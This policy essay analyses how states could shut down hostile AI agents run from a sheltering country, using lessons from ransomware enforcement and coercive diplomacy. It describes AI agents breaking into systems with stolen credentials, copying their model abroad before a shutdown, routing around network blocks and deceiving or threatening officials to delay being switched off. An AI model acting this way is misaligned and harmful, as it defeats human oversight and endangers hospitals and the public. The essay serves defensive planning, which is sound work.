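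If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the most realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts, which take time. A capable AI could cause further delay by deceiving or threatening the people who would give the order. Colgan and colleagues also acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before officials find it and issue an order.

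Some of these problems would be smaller in State H. A government that faces few legal limits could order its electricity company to disconnect the building and send soldiers to switch off the generators. But H does not want to, and the responding states could not use its courts. They could take the fifth step by disconnecting the links outside H's borders, but they would have no lawful way to enter the building.

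Cutting off the site's fuel would not be easy either. Generators supplying three megawatts all year would burn roughly 45,000 barrels of diesel, less than a tenth of the refined oil that the UN allows North Korea to import each year. A single server needs only about 12 kilowatts, which a generator on a trailer could provide.

Larger sites have more weak points. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Responding states could refuse to sell H replacements, but this would affect the site only when its existing equipment broke.

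### Cutting network links

Foreign companies operate many of the cables and exchanges that connect a country to the rest of the internet, and they can disconnect their end in minutes. Some countries depend on very few of these links. North Korea's main connections, for example, run through one Chinese and one Russian company, which have little reason to cut it off. Many of North Korea's hackers also work from other countries, so disconnecting the country would not stop them.

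Disconnecting all of State H would keep the agents from using its cables to reach foreign hospitals, but it would also disrupt H's own hospitals and banks. Blocking only the data centre's addresses would do less harm, but the agents could get around the block by sending their traffic through other addresses in H or through computers abroad that they had already hacked. They mostly exchange text and commands, so a few satellite terminals could carry much of their traffic.

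Copying the model out of the country requires much more capacity. Sending the DeepSeek V4 Pro file takes 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit cable, but would take about four and a half days over a satellite connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. If no copy has left yet, cutting the cables could give responding states several days to find and disable the satellite terminals, though someone could still carry a copy across the border on a drive.

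Responding states should not announce a network cut in advance, because the warning would give the operators time to send a copy of the AI system abroad. Sanctions are different, since a deadline gives the host time to comply. The states would also have to cut every link at once. Thailand cut off the compounds' internet first, which left the gangs months to use Starlink.

### Which links to cut in State H

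The responding states could stop selling chips to State H immediately and tell cloud companies whatever they know about the agents' accounts. Both steps require little of those states and would make it harder for H to expand beyond 2,000 chips or run more agents abroad.

Meanwhile, the responding states could quietly arrange with H's neighbours, internet carriers and satellite companies to block the data centre's traffic at the same time. If a neighbour with close ties to H refused, H could route the traffic through that country. The responding states would then have to filter that country's traffic too, or accept that the block would only slow the agents down.

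Cutting electricity would make sense only if H bought its power from a responding state and the data centre had little backup. Otherwise H's residents would lose power while the agents kept running on diesel.

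## Acting against the sheltered party: Russia and the ransomware groups

Sanctions and network cuts affect a whole country. Responding states can also act against the people the host state is sheltering, by exposing them, seizing their money and disabling the equipment they use abroad. The longest record of such action involves ransomware groups in Russia, which attack foreign hospitals and companies and which Russian police have mostly left alone.

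### What Russia and the groups get from each other

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files, so that the victim must either buy a key from the attackers or restore the files from backups. Most groups also steal copies of the files and threaten to publish them on a leak site, and some no longer encrypt the files. Many groups work like a franchise, in which developers provide the software and servers, partners known as affiliates carry out the attacks, and the two split the ransom. *New pro-Ukraine hacker group targets Russian companies with custom ransomware* (Antoniuk, 2026) calls this model ransomware-as-a-service.

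Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant*, published in 2021, describes the groups' bargain with the Russian state as a mix of spoken and unspoken agreements between criminals and officials. The main rule is not to attack Russia or its neighbours, and some ransomware checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, which covers May 2024 to September 2025, found that operators also forbade attacks on the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Brazil. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, thinks the criminals most likely also pay the security services for protection.

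In return, the state gets information and help that it can deny having asked for. Leaked chats from Conti, once one of the largest groups, mention a list that a member gave to Russian military intelligence and requests from the foreign intelligence service for material on COVID-19. In 2020 Conti broke into Academi, an American private military company, and the Russian government apparently received the files. Dobrynin reported in *SAD i UK javno povezuju bivšeg FSB-ovca s ruskim hakerima* that the American and British governments have also publicly tied a former officer of a Russian special unit to another group, Evil Corp.

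Criminals may exaggerate their connections when they talk to each other, and Recorded Future calls some of this evidence anecdotal. Whom the Russian police arrest under pressure from foreign governments is better evidence.

### Pressing Moscow to make arrests

On 7 May 2021 a group called DarkSide encrypted computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Drivers in the south-east emptied petrol stations during the shutdown. President Joe Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the attackers.

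Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. The two governments also agreed to hold expert talks. Less than three weeks later, another group, REvil, used the Florida software provider Kaseya to spread ransomware to companies around the world. Biden phoned Putin and urged him to act. REvil's websites went offline within days but returned in September. In October, the United States and its partners hacked the group's servers and forced it offline again.

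Russia made no arrests until January 2022, six months after the phone call, when its security service, the FSB, detained 14 REvil suspects. American officials said one of them was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. By then Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, so Moscow may have been showing Washington the cooperation it would lose in a confrontation. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the cooperation ended.

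Only eight of the 14 suspects reached court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025 but were released the same day because the court counted their time in detention. The convictions were for payment card fraud, and the case did not cover REvil's ransomware attacks. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian REvil member arrested at the Polish border in 2021, was extradited to the United States and received a much longer sentence of almost 14 years, Jones (2025) reported.

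Russia can clearly find these people when it wants to. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized servers and money from Cryptex and two related services, which they accused of laundering more than a billion dollars. About a week later, Russian investigators announced they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with the business. Recorded Future argues that a case of this size takes much longer than a week to prepare, so the investigators had probably been watching Cryptex already and acted when foreign pressure made protecting it a liability.

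The leaders of Conti and the related group Trickbot have had far less trouble. German police name Vitalii Kovalev as the head of both, and another hacker claimed in leaked chats that Kovalev had links to the FSB. Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him by September 2025. It reasons that money launderers are expendable to Russia, while groups that supply intelligence are worth protecting. Russia also jailed an officer for taking hackers' bribes. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh 2024) interprets this as an effort to keep control of the protection racket.

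### Exposing members and seizing ransoms

An indictment makes foreign travel dangerous for hackers in Russia, though it cannot bring them out of the country. Sanctions on a named hacker also make it illegal for many victims to pay the ransom. After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, the group kept changing the brand of ransomware it used so that victims would not know whom they were paying.

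Few suspects now travel abroad. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes the arrest abroad of a former FSB employee as unusual. Russia can also get valuable prisoners back, as it did with two convicted hackers in a prisoner exchange in August 2024 and a cryptocurrency launderer in February 2025. A well-connected hacker can therefore hope to serve only part of a foreign prison sentence.

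Governments have nonetheless widened their targets. In July 2026 the European Union and Britain imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions on Russia. Stan (2026) reports in *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* that the package included a front company that recruited hackers from universities. A student with no criminal record has more to lose from being sanctioned than a gang leader who already expects never to leave Russia.

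Investigators can sometimes recover a ransom. Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so the FBI could trace Colonial's payment to a particular address. It had obtained the private key to that address, though it did not explain how, and in June 2021 it seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin. DarkSide had already announced that it was closing after losing its servers and funds, but by late July a new group, BlackMatter, was using very similar software and looking for victims.

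Such recoveries remain small compared with the groups' income. Police froze €41 million in cryptocurrency in June 2026 (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Opération Endgame*). That is about a twentieth of a year's known ransom payments, and some of it may not have come from ransoms. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) explains that companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar or another currency, often freeze criminals' holdings. Ransomware groups mostly use bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

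### Police takedowns

In February 2024 police from ten countries took over the leak site of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group. They seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and used the site to publish the group's secrets. LockBit opened a new site within a week. In May the authorities named its alleged leader, and Britain's National Crime Agency said the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69.

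LockBit declined slowly. It recovered for a time, but *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the group claimed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had left the top ten by the third. Besides pressure from police, LockBit faced a leak of its internal data by an unknown hacker in 2025. Other groups took its place, and the two largest, Qilin and The Gentlemen, claimed a total of 705 victims from July to September 2026.

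Operation Endgame, which European and American police began in May 2024, targets an earlier stage of the attack. It focuses on programs that infect computers and steal passwords, whose makers sell or rent them to ransomware groups. *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the operation removed one of these programs, SocGholish, from 15,000 websites in June 2026. In November, police in nine countries seized another 235 servers and found stolen credentials belonging to 6.4 million victims.

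These programs also return after police disrupt them. After police and technology companies disrupted a password stealer called Lumma in May 2025, its sellers moved to private channels, and by the end of August they were advertising openly again. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that 102 of the servers seized in November belonged to StealC, which police had already acted against in June.

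The takedowns did more lasting harm to trust. Recorded Future found that established groups advertised for affiliates less openly after Endgame began. Operators preferred Russian speakers because they suspected English speakers of being researchers or police, and some made newcomers put down a deposit, such as $5,000, before joining. When the Black Basta group learned that someone connected to REvil had been arrested, it wiped the cryptocurrency wallets it had shared with that person.

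Distrust split the ransomware market among more groups but did not shrink it. According to Davison, the ten largest groups accounted for 71 percent of claimed victims in the first quarter of 2026 and 49 percent in the third. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 between the second and third quarters.

New groups can start easily because ransomware code is already in circulation. Recorded Future counted 192 new ransomware variants from May to December 2024 and 236 from January to September 2025, most of them built from leaked code, including LockBit's. The company calls this stable growth, though the monthly rate rose only from 24 to 26. Arresting LockBit's developers would not take the code away from anyone who had already downloaded it.

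### Hosting firms that ignore complaints

Ransomware groups need servers, but ordinary hosting companies close accounts when victims complain. "Bulletproof" hosts ignore the complaints and charge more. In 2025 Western governments sanctioned several of these hosts, with mixed results.

| Host | What happened to it | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | Western sanctions | Its website stayed up, though some criminals called the service dead |
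| Stark Industries | EU sanctions | It had probably read about them in the press and moved some equipment to a Moscow company beforehand |
| Aeza | Arrests in Russia in April, then American and British sanctions | It moved part of its network to Serbian and British companies and kept using Russian payment systems |

Aeza suffered more from the Russian arrests than from the sanctions. Moscow had tolerated Aeza's work for hackers, but the police accused its executives of hosting a drug market that served Russians. Customers then complained of failures and frozen payments, and rival hosting companies offered to take them on. As this case shows, a state may act quickly once a business it shelters causes trouble at home.

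A seizure gives a supplier less time to move than a sanction does. In May 2026, European police took down First VPN Service, which helped ransomware groups hide their location. The United States did not sanction it until July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). However, police can seize only servers within their reach, and a supplier's next server would be safest in Russia.

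### Whether the measures reduced ransomware

The tracing firm Chainalysis publishes the most widely used estimates of ransom payments. These estimates are minimums, and the firm raises them as it identifies more of the groups' accounts. Several security firms use leak sites to count attacks.

| Period | Ransoms paid | Victims who paid | Change in claimed attacks from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
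| 2021 | About $1 billion | No figure | +85% |
| 2022 | About $0.6 billion | 79% | +4% |
| 2023 | About $1.25 billion | 72% | +49% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% | +11% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 29% | +50% |
| January–June 2026 | No total yet | No figure | +6% |
| July–September 2026 | No total yet | Just over 20% | +61% |

The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the payment totals for 2024 and 2025, with the 2025 total expected to reach $900 million. For years up to 2025, the share of victims who paid comes from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The figure for late 2026 comes from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) and covers only the response firm's clients. The changes in attacks come from Palo Alto Networks up to 2023, Cyberint for 2024 and Chainalysis for 2025.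 For 2026 they come from Bitdefender, as reported in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026), and Comparitech, as reported in Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

The drop in ransom payments in 2022 probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with the police. Conti declared its support for Russia, someone leaked its chats in response, and the group broke up within months. Victims also worried that paying a group so close to the Russian government would violate sanctions. In 2023, ransomware groups had their most profitable year on record.

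Takedowns deserve more of the credit for the fall in ransom payments in 2024. Payments did not fall in the first half of that year, but dropped by about a third in the second, after a police operation against LockBit and the shutdown of ALPHV, another large group. Three months after the FBI seized its website, ALPHV had kept a $22 million ransom without paying the affiliate who earned it. Affiliates of both groups had to find new partners.

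The main change since then is that far fewer victims pay. If Chainalysis's payment rates and attack counts cover the same victims, the number who paid fell by about a third in 2025, even though attacks rose by half. Total payments fell by only 8 percent because the average payment rose.

Police action explains only part of these refusals. Among Coveware's clients, the share who paid had already dropped from 85 percent in early 2019 to 29 percent at the end of 2023, before the LockBit takedown, as companies got better backups and faced more scrutiny from regulators. The takedown gave victims another reason to refuse, because it showed that LockBit's servers still held data the group had promised to delete once victims paid. In 2026, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep the attacks on them secret.

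Attack counts are less reliable than the payment figures, though they look worse. Groups mostly list victims who have not paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse. Some groups also invent claims or copy them. Recorded Future found that 90 percent of the victims listed by one group, Babuk 2.0, had already appeared on other groups' sites. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks that Comparitech counted from July to September 2026.

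Exaggeration is unlikely to explain a 61 percent rise in a year, especially since Davison also reports a record quarter, based on Check Point's separate count of 2,830 victims. Coker suggests that AI may be helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The measures have probably reduced the groups' earnings, but there is little sign that they have reduced the number of attacks. Claimed attacks on healthcare rose by 39 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

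### Acting against State H's operators

Like a ransomware group, State H's agents would use rented servers, hacked computers and stolen passwords abroad. Police there could seize the servers under their own laws without H's help. Recovering the passwords would be especially useful, since OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face. Hospitals that learned which of their passwords H's agents held could change them the same day.

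The agents would probably find replacements soon. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, found that the average price of access to a hacked organisation fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Agents may also be able to carry out the rest of an attack themselves. In July 2026 researchers identified JadePuffer, believed to be the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by AI. If H's agents steal research instead of demanding ransoms, hospitals cannot reduce H's profit by refusing to pay.

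Police have some experience disrupting software that has no central server. On 31 August 2026 an international operation disrupted Sality, a network of up to a million infected computers that passed instructions directly to one another. According to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), investigators redirected the computers' traffic away from the criminals. The same method might interrupt AI agents that run on hacked machines and coordinate over the internet. It would not stop a copy of the model on its own server, because that copy can keep running without contact with the others.

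It would be hard to make the agents distrust each other. Criminals ask for deposits because a new partner might be a police officer, but OpenAI's agents shared their message board without any such checks. If responding states could post to H's equivalent, they might exploit that openness by planting false passwords that raised an alarm when an agent tried one. A capable model might learn to check for such traps.

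Breaking up the operation could also make matters worse. When a ransomware group splits, the new groups may lack its best programmers, and Chainalysis notes that many use software so badly designed that experts can undo its encryption. But a copy of H's model would be as capable as the original. If pressure drove four engineers to leave with a copy each, responding states would have four more operations to find, each limited only by the chips it could get.

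The engineers have much the same weaknesses as gang members. They may want to travel, work for a foreign company or send their children to university abroad. Sanctions and indictments would threaten those plans, and a reward might persuade one of them to reveal who gives the orders and whether a copy of the system has left the site. Junior staff are the better targets because the leaders of a state project could expect the protection that Conti's leaders seem to enjoy.

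If H only tolerates the operators, it might give them up as Russia gave up Cryptex. But arrests alone would leave H with the chips and the model. One user of a Russian hacking forum predicted that arrested hackers would have to work for the government "in a golden cage with a collar", and H could likewise make the arrested operators run the agents for the state. Responding states should therefore ask H to let inspectors seal the servers before it arrests anyone.

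Before naming the engineers in public, they should also offer them immunity and a new home abroad in exchange for information and any copies of the model. An engineer who expects prison has a reason to flee with a copy to sell. The offer would give that engineer a better choice, though nobody could be sure that the engineer had handed over every copy.

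## Threats and offers: coercive diplomacy

An engineer who defects could tell the responding states a lot, but only State H's government can agree to close the site. Through coercive diplomacy, which stops short of war, the responding states could threaten that government with force if it refuses and offer it something if it agrees. Governments have tried coercive diplomacy on Libya, the Taliban and Syria, with very different results.

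### Why stopping something is harder than preventing it

Before H launched its agents, other governments could have tried to deter it by threatening to retaliate. Now they have to make H switch off agents that are already running. The economist Thomas Schelling called this compellence, the use of threats to make someone act or stop acting.

A government that wants to deter can set a limit and wait, but one that wants to compel has to act first, and others may doubt that it will. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubted Churchill when he said the British would fight on the beaches. Going to war over Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, and a government has to make threats of that kind persuasive, including a threat to bomb a data centre in a distant country.

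Giving in is also harder for the target. A government that backs away from an attack can claim it never planned one, but H would have to switch off its agents publicly. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists other explanations scholars have offered: yielding may invite more demands, it is humiliating, and people resist losing what they already have.

The target also has to believe that complying will spare it. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, even an unspoken one, that the victim can avoid the pain. If H expected an attack whatever it did, it might as well keep the agents.

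### George's forms and conditions

The political scientist Alexander George did much of the early work on when such threats succeed. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons use "coercive diplomacy" only for threats meant to make an opponent stop or undo something, and call threats meant to take something from a victim "blackmail". A government practising coercive diplomacy may use a little force, but only enough to show that it would use more. George distinguished four forms of coercive diplomacy.

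| Form | What the threatening government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Makes a demand, sets a deadline and threatens a serious punishment | The UN demand that Iraq leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991 |
| Tacit ultimatum | Conveys the urgency and the threat without stating both | The American oil embargo on Japan in July 1941 |
| Gradual turning of the screw | Warns that it will increase the pressure step by step, without a deadline | UN sanctions on Iraq in the months before that ultimatum |
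| Try-and-see | Makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits | American pressure on the warring sides in Bosnia in early 1993 |

An ultimatum applies the most pressure but carries the most risk. The target may think it is a bluff, find it too humiliating to accept, or attack first, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor. The target may also try to weaken the coalition against it by meeting only part of the demand. American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial withdrawal from Kuwait, and H could similarly open one hall of its data centre and keep the rest shut.

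George and Simons compared seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy between 1941 and 1991 and found eight conditions that favour success. The threatening government needs a clear aim, strong motivation, firm leadership, and support at home and abroad. The other four conditions seemed to matter most. The target must believe that its opponent cares more about the dispute than it does, that it has to answer soon, and that refusing will bring something much worse, and the terms of the settlement must be precise.

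Of the seven cases, only the crises over Laos in 1961–62 and Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 met all four of these conditions. They were also the only clear successes, though President Kennedy made concessions in both. Over Cuba, he promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The sample is small, and the scholars already knew how each case had ended when they judged the conditions.

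### How often threats work

Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's collection *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003) covers American attempts of the 1990s and after, including those in Haiti, Kosovo, Iraq and North Korea. It counts only attempts that involved a threat of force. If the United States had to fight a full-scale war to get its way, Art counts the attempt as a failure. About two in three attempts failed. Combined with George's cases, the success rate was 32 percent, according to Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*

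Some of those failures may never have been serious attempts. Art acknowledges that leaders sometimes make a threat to show voters they have tried everything before going to war. Norton, who reviewed the book, adds that a government already set on war loses little by making a threat first.

Sechser's broader dataset contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation in some material way, and threatened military force if it did not. He counts a threat as successful only if the target fully complied, which happened in 87 cases, or 41 percent. A more recent summary, *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), gives a 35 percent success rate for compellence. Both figures are close to the success rate of economic sanctions, which is about a third.

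Stronger states' threats succeeded less often. Threats succeeded 36 percent of the time when the threatening state spent more on its military than the target, and 60 percent of the time when it spent less. Nuclear powers that threatened states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. These are simple comparisons, and part of the gap may arise because weaker states make threats only when they expect them to work.

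Sechser offers another explanation in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A target worries that giving in will make it look easy to push around. The threatening state could offset this worry by demanding less or offering more in return, but strong states tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation. His example is the Soviet Union's demand for Finnish territory in 1939. The Soviet Union was vastly stronger and offered other land in exchange, but Finland refused, and the two countries went to war.

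If this is right, a strong state might do better by limiting what it can demand later. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), Sechser found that threats succeeded more often when something limited the threatening state's ability to make new ones.

### A model of the host's choice

A simple model can show how threats, offers and fear of further demands combine. The host complies if

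$$I-qD>V-pL.$$

On the left, $I$ is the value of the offer, $q$ is the chance that the responding states will make further demands, and $D$ is the loss those demands would cause. On the right, $V$ is the value of keeping the AI, $p$ is the chance of punishment for refusing, and $L$ is the loss the punishment would cause.

Suppose $V=10$, $p=0.3$, $L=20$, $I=5$, $q=0.2$ and $D=10$. Complying is worth $5-2=3$ and refusing is worth $10-6=4$, so the host refuses. If the responding states raise $p$ to 0.4, refusing is worth only 2 and the host complies. They could also keep $p$ at 0.3 and lower $q$ to 0.05, which makes complying worth 4.5, more than the 4 from refusing.

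It is hard to raise $p$ without also raising $q$. Moving bombers to a base near H would make a strike more believable, but H might also conclude that the state that sent them would soon want more than the data centre. If $p$ rose to 0.4 and $q$ to 0.4, complying would be worth 1 and refusing 2, so H would still refuse. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls a similar problem the assurance dilemma. The more credible a threat of punishment is, the less credible the promise not to punish a target that complies.

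The model leaves out that last danger because it assumes that a host that complies escapes punishment. If H expected a one-in-ten chance of a strike even after complying, its expected loss from complying would rise by $0.1\times20=2$, and raising $p$ to 0.4 would no longer be enough. The model also treats the host as one person with accurate beliefs, but leaders may misjudge a threat or protect their own power even when that harms their country. A host that has lost control of its AI cannot comply, even if the bargain is a good one.

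Analysts can also easily pick numbers afterwards that fit any outcome. George warned against concluding in this way that a threat must have been too weak because it failed. A fairer test is to look at what leaders asked for during the negotiations and what changed shortly before they decided.

### Two demands for suspects

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991 and demanded that Libya hand them over. When Libya refused, the UN Security Council banned arms sales to the country and flights to and from it in 1992, and froze Libyan funds abroad the next year.

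Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, proposed a trial in a neutral country in March 1992. The United States and Britain accepted the idea only in August 1998, when they offered a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. By then African and Arab governments were pushing to lift the sanctions, and Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the prospects of keeping them in place were fading.

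The remaining obstacle was Gaddafi's fear that the trial would become a way to remove him. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, passed on assurances that the suspects would face questions only about the bombing and that the trial would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". Libya handed over both suspects on 5 April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. The court convicted one and acquitted the other.

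The model fits this case well. Gaddafi valued the suspects far less than an end to the sanctions, and he agreed once he had reason to think that $q$ was low. International support for pressure on Libya was weakening, so a growing threat cannot explain the timing.

The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, faced a similar demand. In August 1998 al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at the group's Afghan camps and asked the Taliban to hand over al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden. Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, has said that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, agreed in June 1998 to hand bin Laden over but angrily refused in September, after the missile strikes.

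The Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and tightened them in December 2000. American officials raised the issue of bin Laden with the Taliban more than 30 times before September 2001. The Taliban suggested trying him in Afghanistan or before Islamic scholars, but the United States rejected these proposals because it saw them as a way to protect him.

For the period before September 2001, the model correctly predicts that the Taliban would refuse to hand over bin Laden. He supplied fighters for their civil war and, by later American estimates, $10 million to $20 million a year. The American threat looked weak because the United States had not struck Afghanistan after al-Qaida killed 17 sailors on the destroyer *Cole* in October 2000. The Taliban wanted diplomatic recognition, but handing over bin Laden would not have earned it, because Washington also objected to their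 treatment of women and to the drug trade.

The model fits events less well after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over all of al-Qaida's leaders, close every training camp and give the United States full access to the sites, and he ruled out negotiation. An attack was now almost certain, and it would probably remove the Taliban from power. Omar still refused. He told Voice of America that he had to choose between God's promise and Bush's, and that he trusted God's. The bombing began on 7 October, and a week later a senior Taliban official offered to send bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped. Bush refused, and the Taliban lost their last major city in December.

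Omar may have misjudged $L$, thinking that his movement could outlast the Americans as Afghan fighters had outlasted the Soviet army. Or he may have valued his religious standing more than his government, in which case $V$ was too high for any threat to outweigh.

### Libya gives up its weapons programmes

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. American and British forces had invaded Iraq that March and captured Saddam Hussein six days before the announcement. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the war with Libya's decision.

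Martin Indyk, who had led secret American talks with Libya, disagreed. He said that in May 1999 Libya had offered to give up the weapons. American negotiators had put the offer aside because they wanted to settle the Lockerbie case first. Jentleson and Whytock also point to Libya's economy. Much of its oil equipment was American, and it could not modernise without American companies. In 1998 Gaddafi had sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against the hard-liners.

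Libya's later purchases make the 1999 offer look less sincere. Libya received two advanced centrifuges in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 more, and in late 2001 or early 2002 it obtained a blueprint for a nuclear bomb. According to British accounts, it wasn't ready to bargain seriously until March 2003. That October, the United States and its partners stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and soon afterwards Libya let American and British experts into its weapons sites.

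*The Libyan Debate* (2017) argues that ordinary diplomacy cannot explain why Libya acted when it did. But it also finds that the Bush administration made no explicit threat and set no deadline, so the case isn't typical coercion either. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force played a part but was probably not the most important factor. Still, the invasion and the intercepted ship probably explain much of the timing. They made punishment seem more likely and a secret programme less useful, which raised $p$ and lowered $V$.

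Threats alone had failed before. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya, including Gaddafi's family compound, while trying to bring down his government. He had little to gain by complying and responded with more terrorist attacks. In 2003 he again asked for assurances that the United States would drop the goal of removing him, and this time he got them.

### What Gaddafi's fall did to later promises

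In February 2011 Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi, and in March NATO members and their partners began bombing his forces under a Security Council resolution to protect civilians. Rebels captured and killed him in October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that the intervening governments mainly aimed to overthrow him, which they denied at the time.

Other governments cared more about the sequence of events than about the motives. Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. In 2018, US national security adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, and North Korea threatened to cancel its summit with President Donald Trump.

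The United States and Britain had kept to the bargain for seven years, and the uprising began inside Libya. Gaddafi was also years from a usable bomb in 2003, so he might not have had one by 2011 even if he had kept working on it. But a leader deciding whether to disarm now has to consider what foreign governments might do if his people rebel. Written promises from the United States and Britain are worth less than they were in 2003, so a host will want protection that does not depend on their goodwill.

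### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria accepted a deal just two years after Gaddafi's death, but it had a protector. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line and now threatened to bomb Syria from the air. Britain's parliament voted against joining the strikes, and Obama asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get.

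On 9 September 2013 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day, and Syria agreed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country by ship on 23 June 2014.

The model can explain why Assad accepted. Even a limited American attack might have tipped the civil war against him. The demand left him in power, and Russia, which could veto any Security Council resolution, had helped write the terms. But Assad could also agree and then cheat, an option the model leaves out.

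Inspectors later found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. In April 2017 its air force used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the Convention's inspectors said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, though Assad's government had declared fewer than 30.

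Adding this choice to the model takes one more letter. Let $c$ be the chance that others discover the cheating, and suppose that the host then loses the offer and faces the original threat. If a hidden AI is as useful as an open one, cheating pays when

$$V>c\,(pL+I).$$

With the earlier numbers and $p=0.4$, the condition for cheating becomes $10>13c$, so a host that accepts the bargain will cheat unless the chance of discovery is above 77 percent. If the responding states have already delivered everything they offered and cannot take it back, the condition is $10>8c$, and the host will cheat even if discovery is certain.

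The Syrian deal still did a lot of good, because Assad could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals he gave up. But a host that hands over an AI and keeps a copy loses almost nothing, because it can still run the copy.

### A bargain with State H

The responding states should demand no more than is needed to stop the attacks. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, notes that larger demands carry a greater risk of war, and the Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* found that vague American demands succeeded less often. A demand to "stop endangering other countries" would be large and vague. A better demand is a freeze, like North Korea's in 1994, that keeps the agents switched off and the servers under seal. H would not have to admit to the break-ins or delete the model, and it could describe the inspectors' visit as a safety check.

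H will want something in exchange. If it values the AI for research or public services, the responding states could give its universities and hospitals access to a safer model that runs abroad. They could also rent computing power to H in their own data centres. Both are better than sending chips, because the suppliers can see how H uses these services and can cut off access if it cheats. Later the responding states could offer to buy H's chips, even at smugglers' prices, and inspectors could watch the chips leave the country.

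Rewarding H might encourage other governments to shelter a dangerous AI. The responding states could reduce that risk by offering any country access to safe models if it accepts the same checks, so that H gains little from having sheltered one. This works best if H merely tolerates the operators. If the site is H's own military project, H will have little interest in a substitute that foreigners can switch off.

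Such a host would care more about its security. The responding states could promise in writing not to attack the site or try to overthrow the government while the seals are in place. After Libya, H would have reason to doubt them, so a country that H trusts should help negotiate the promise and supply some of the inspectors.

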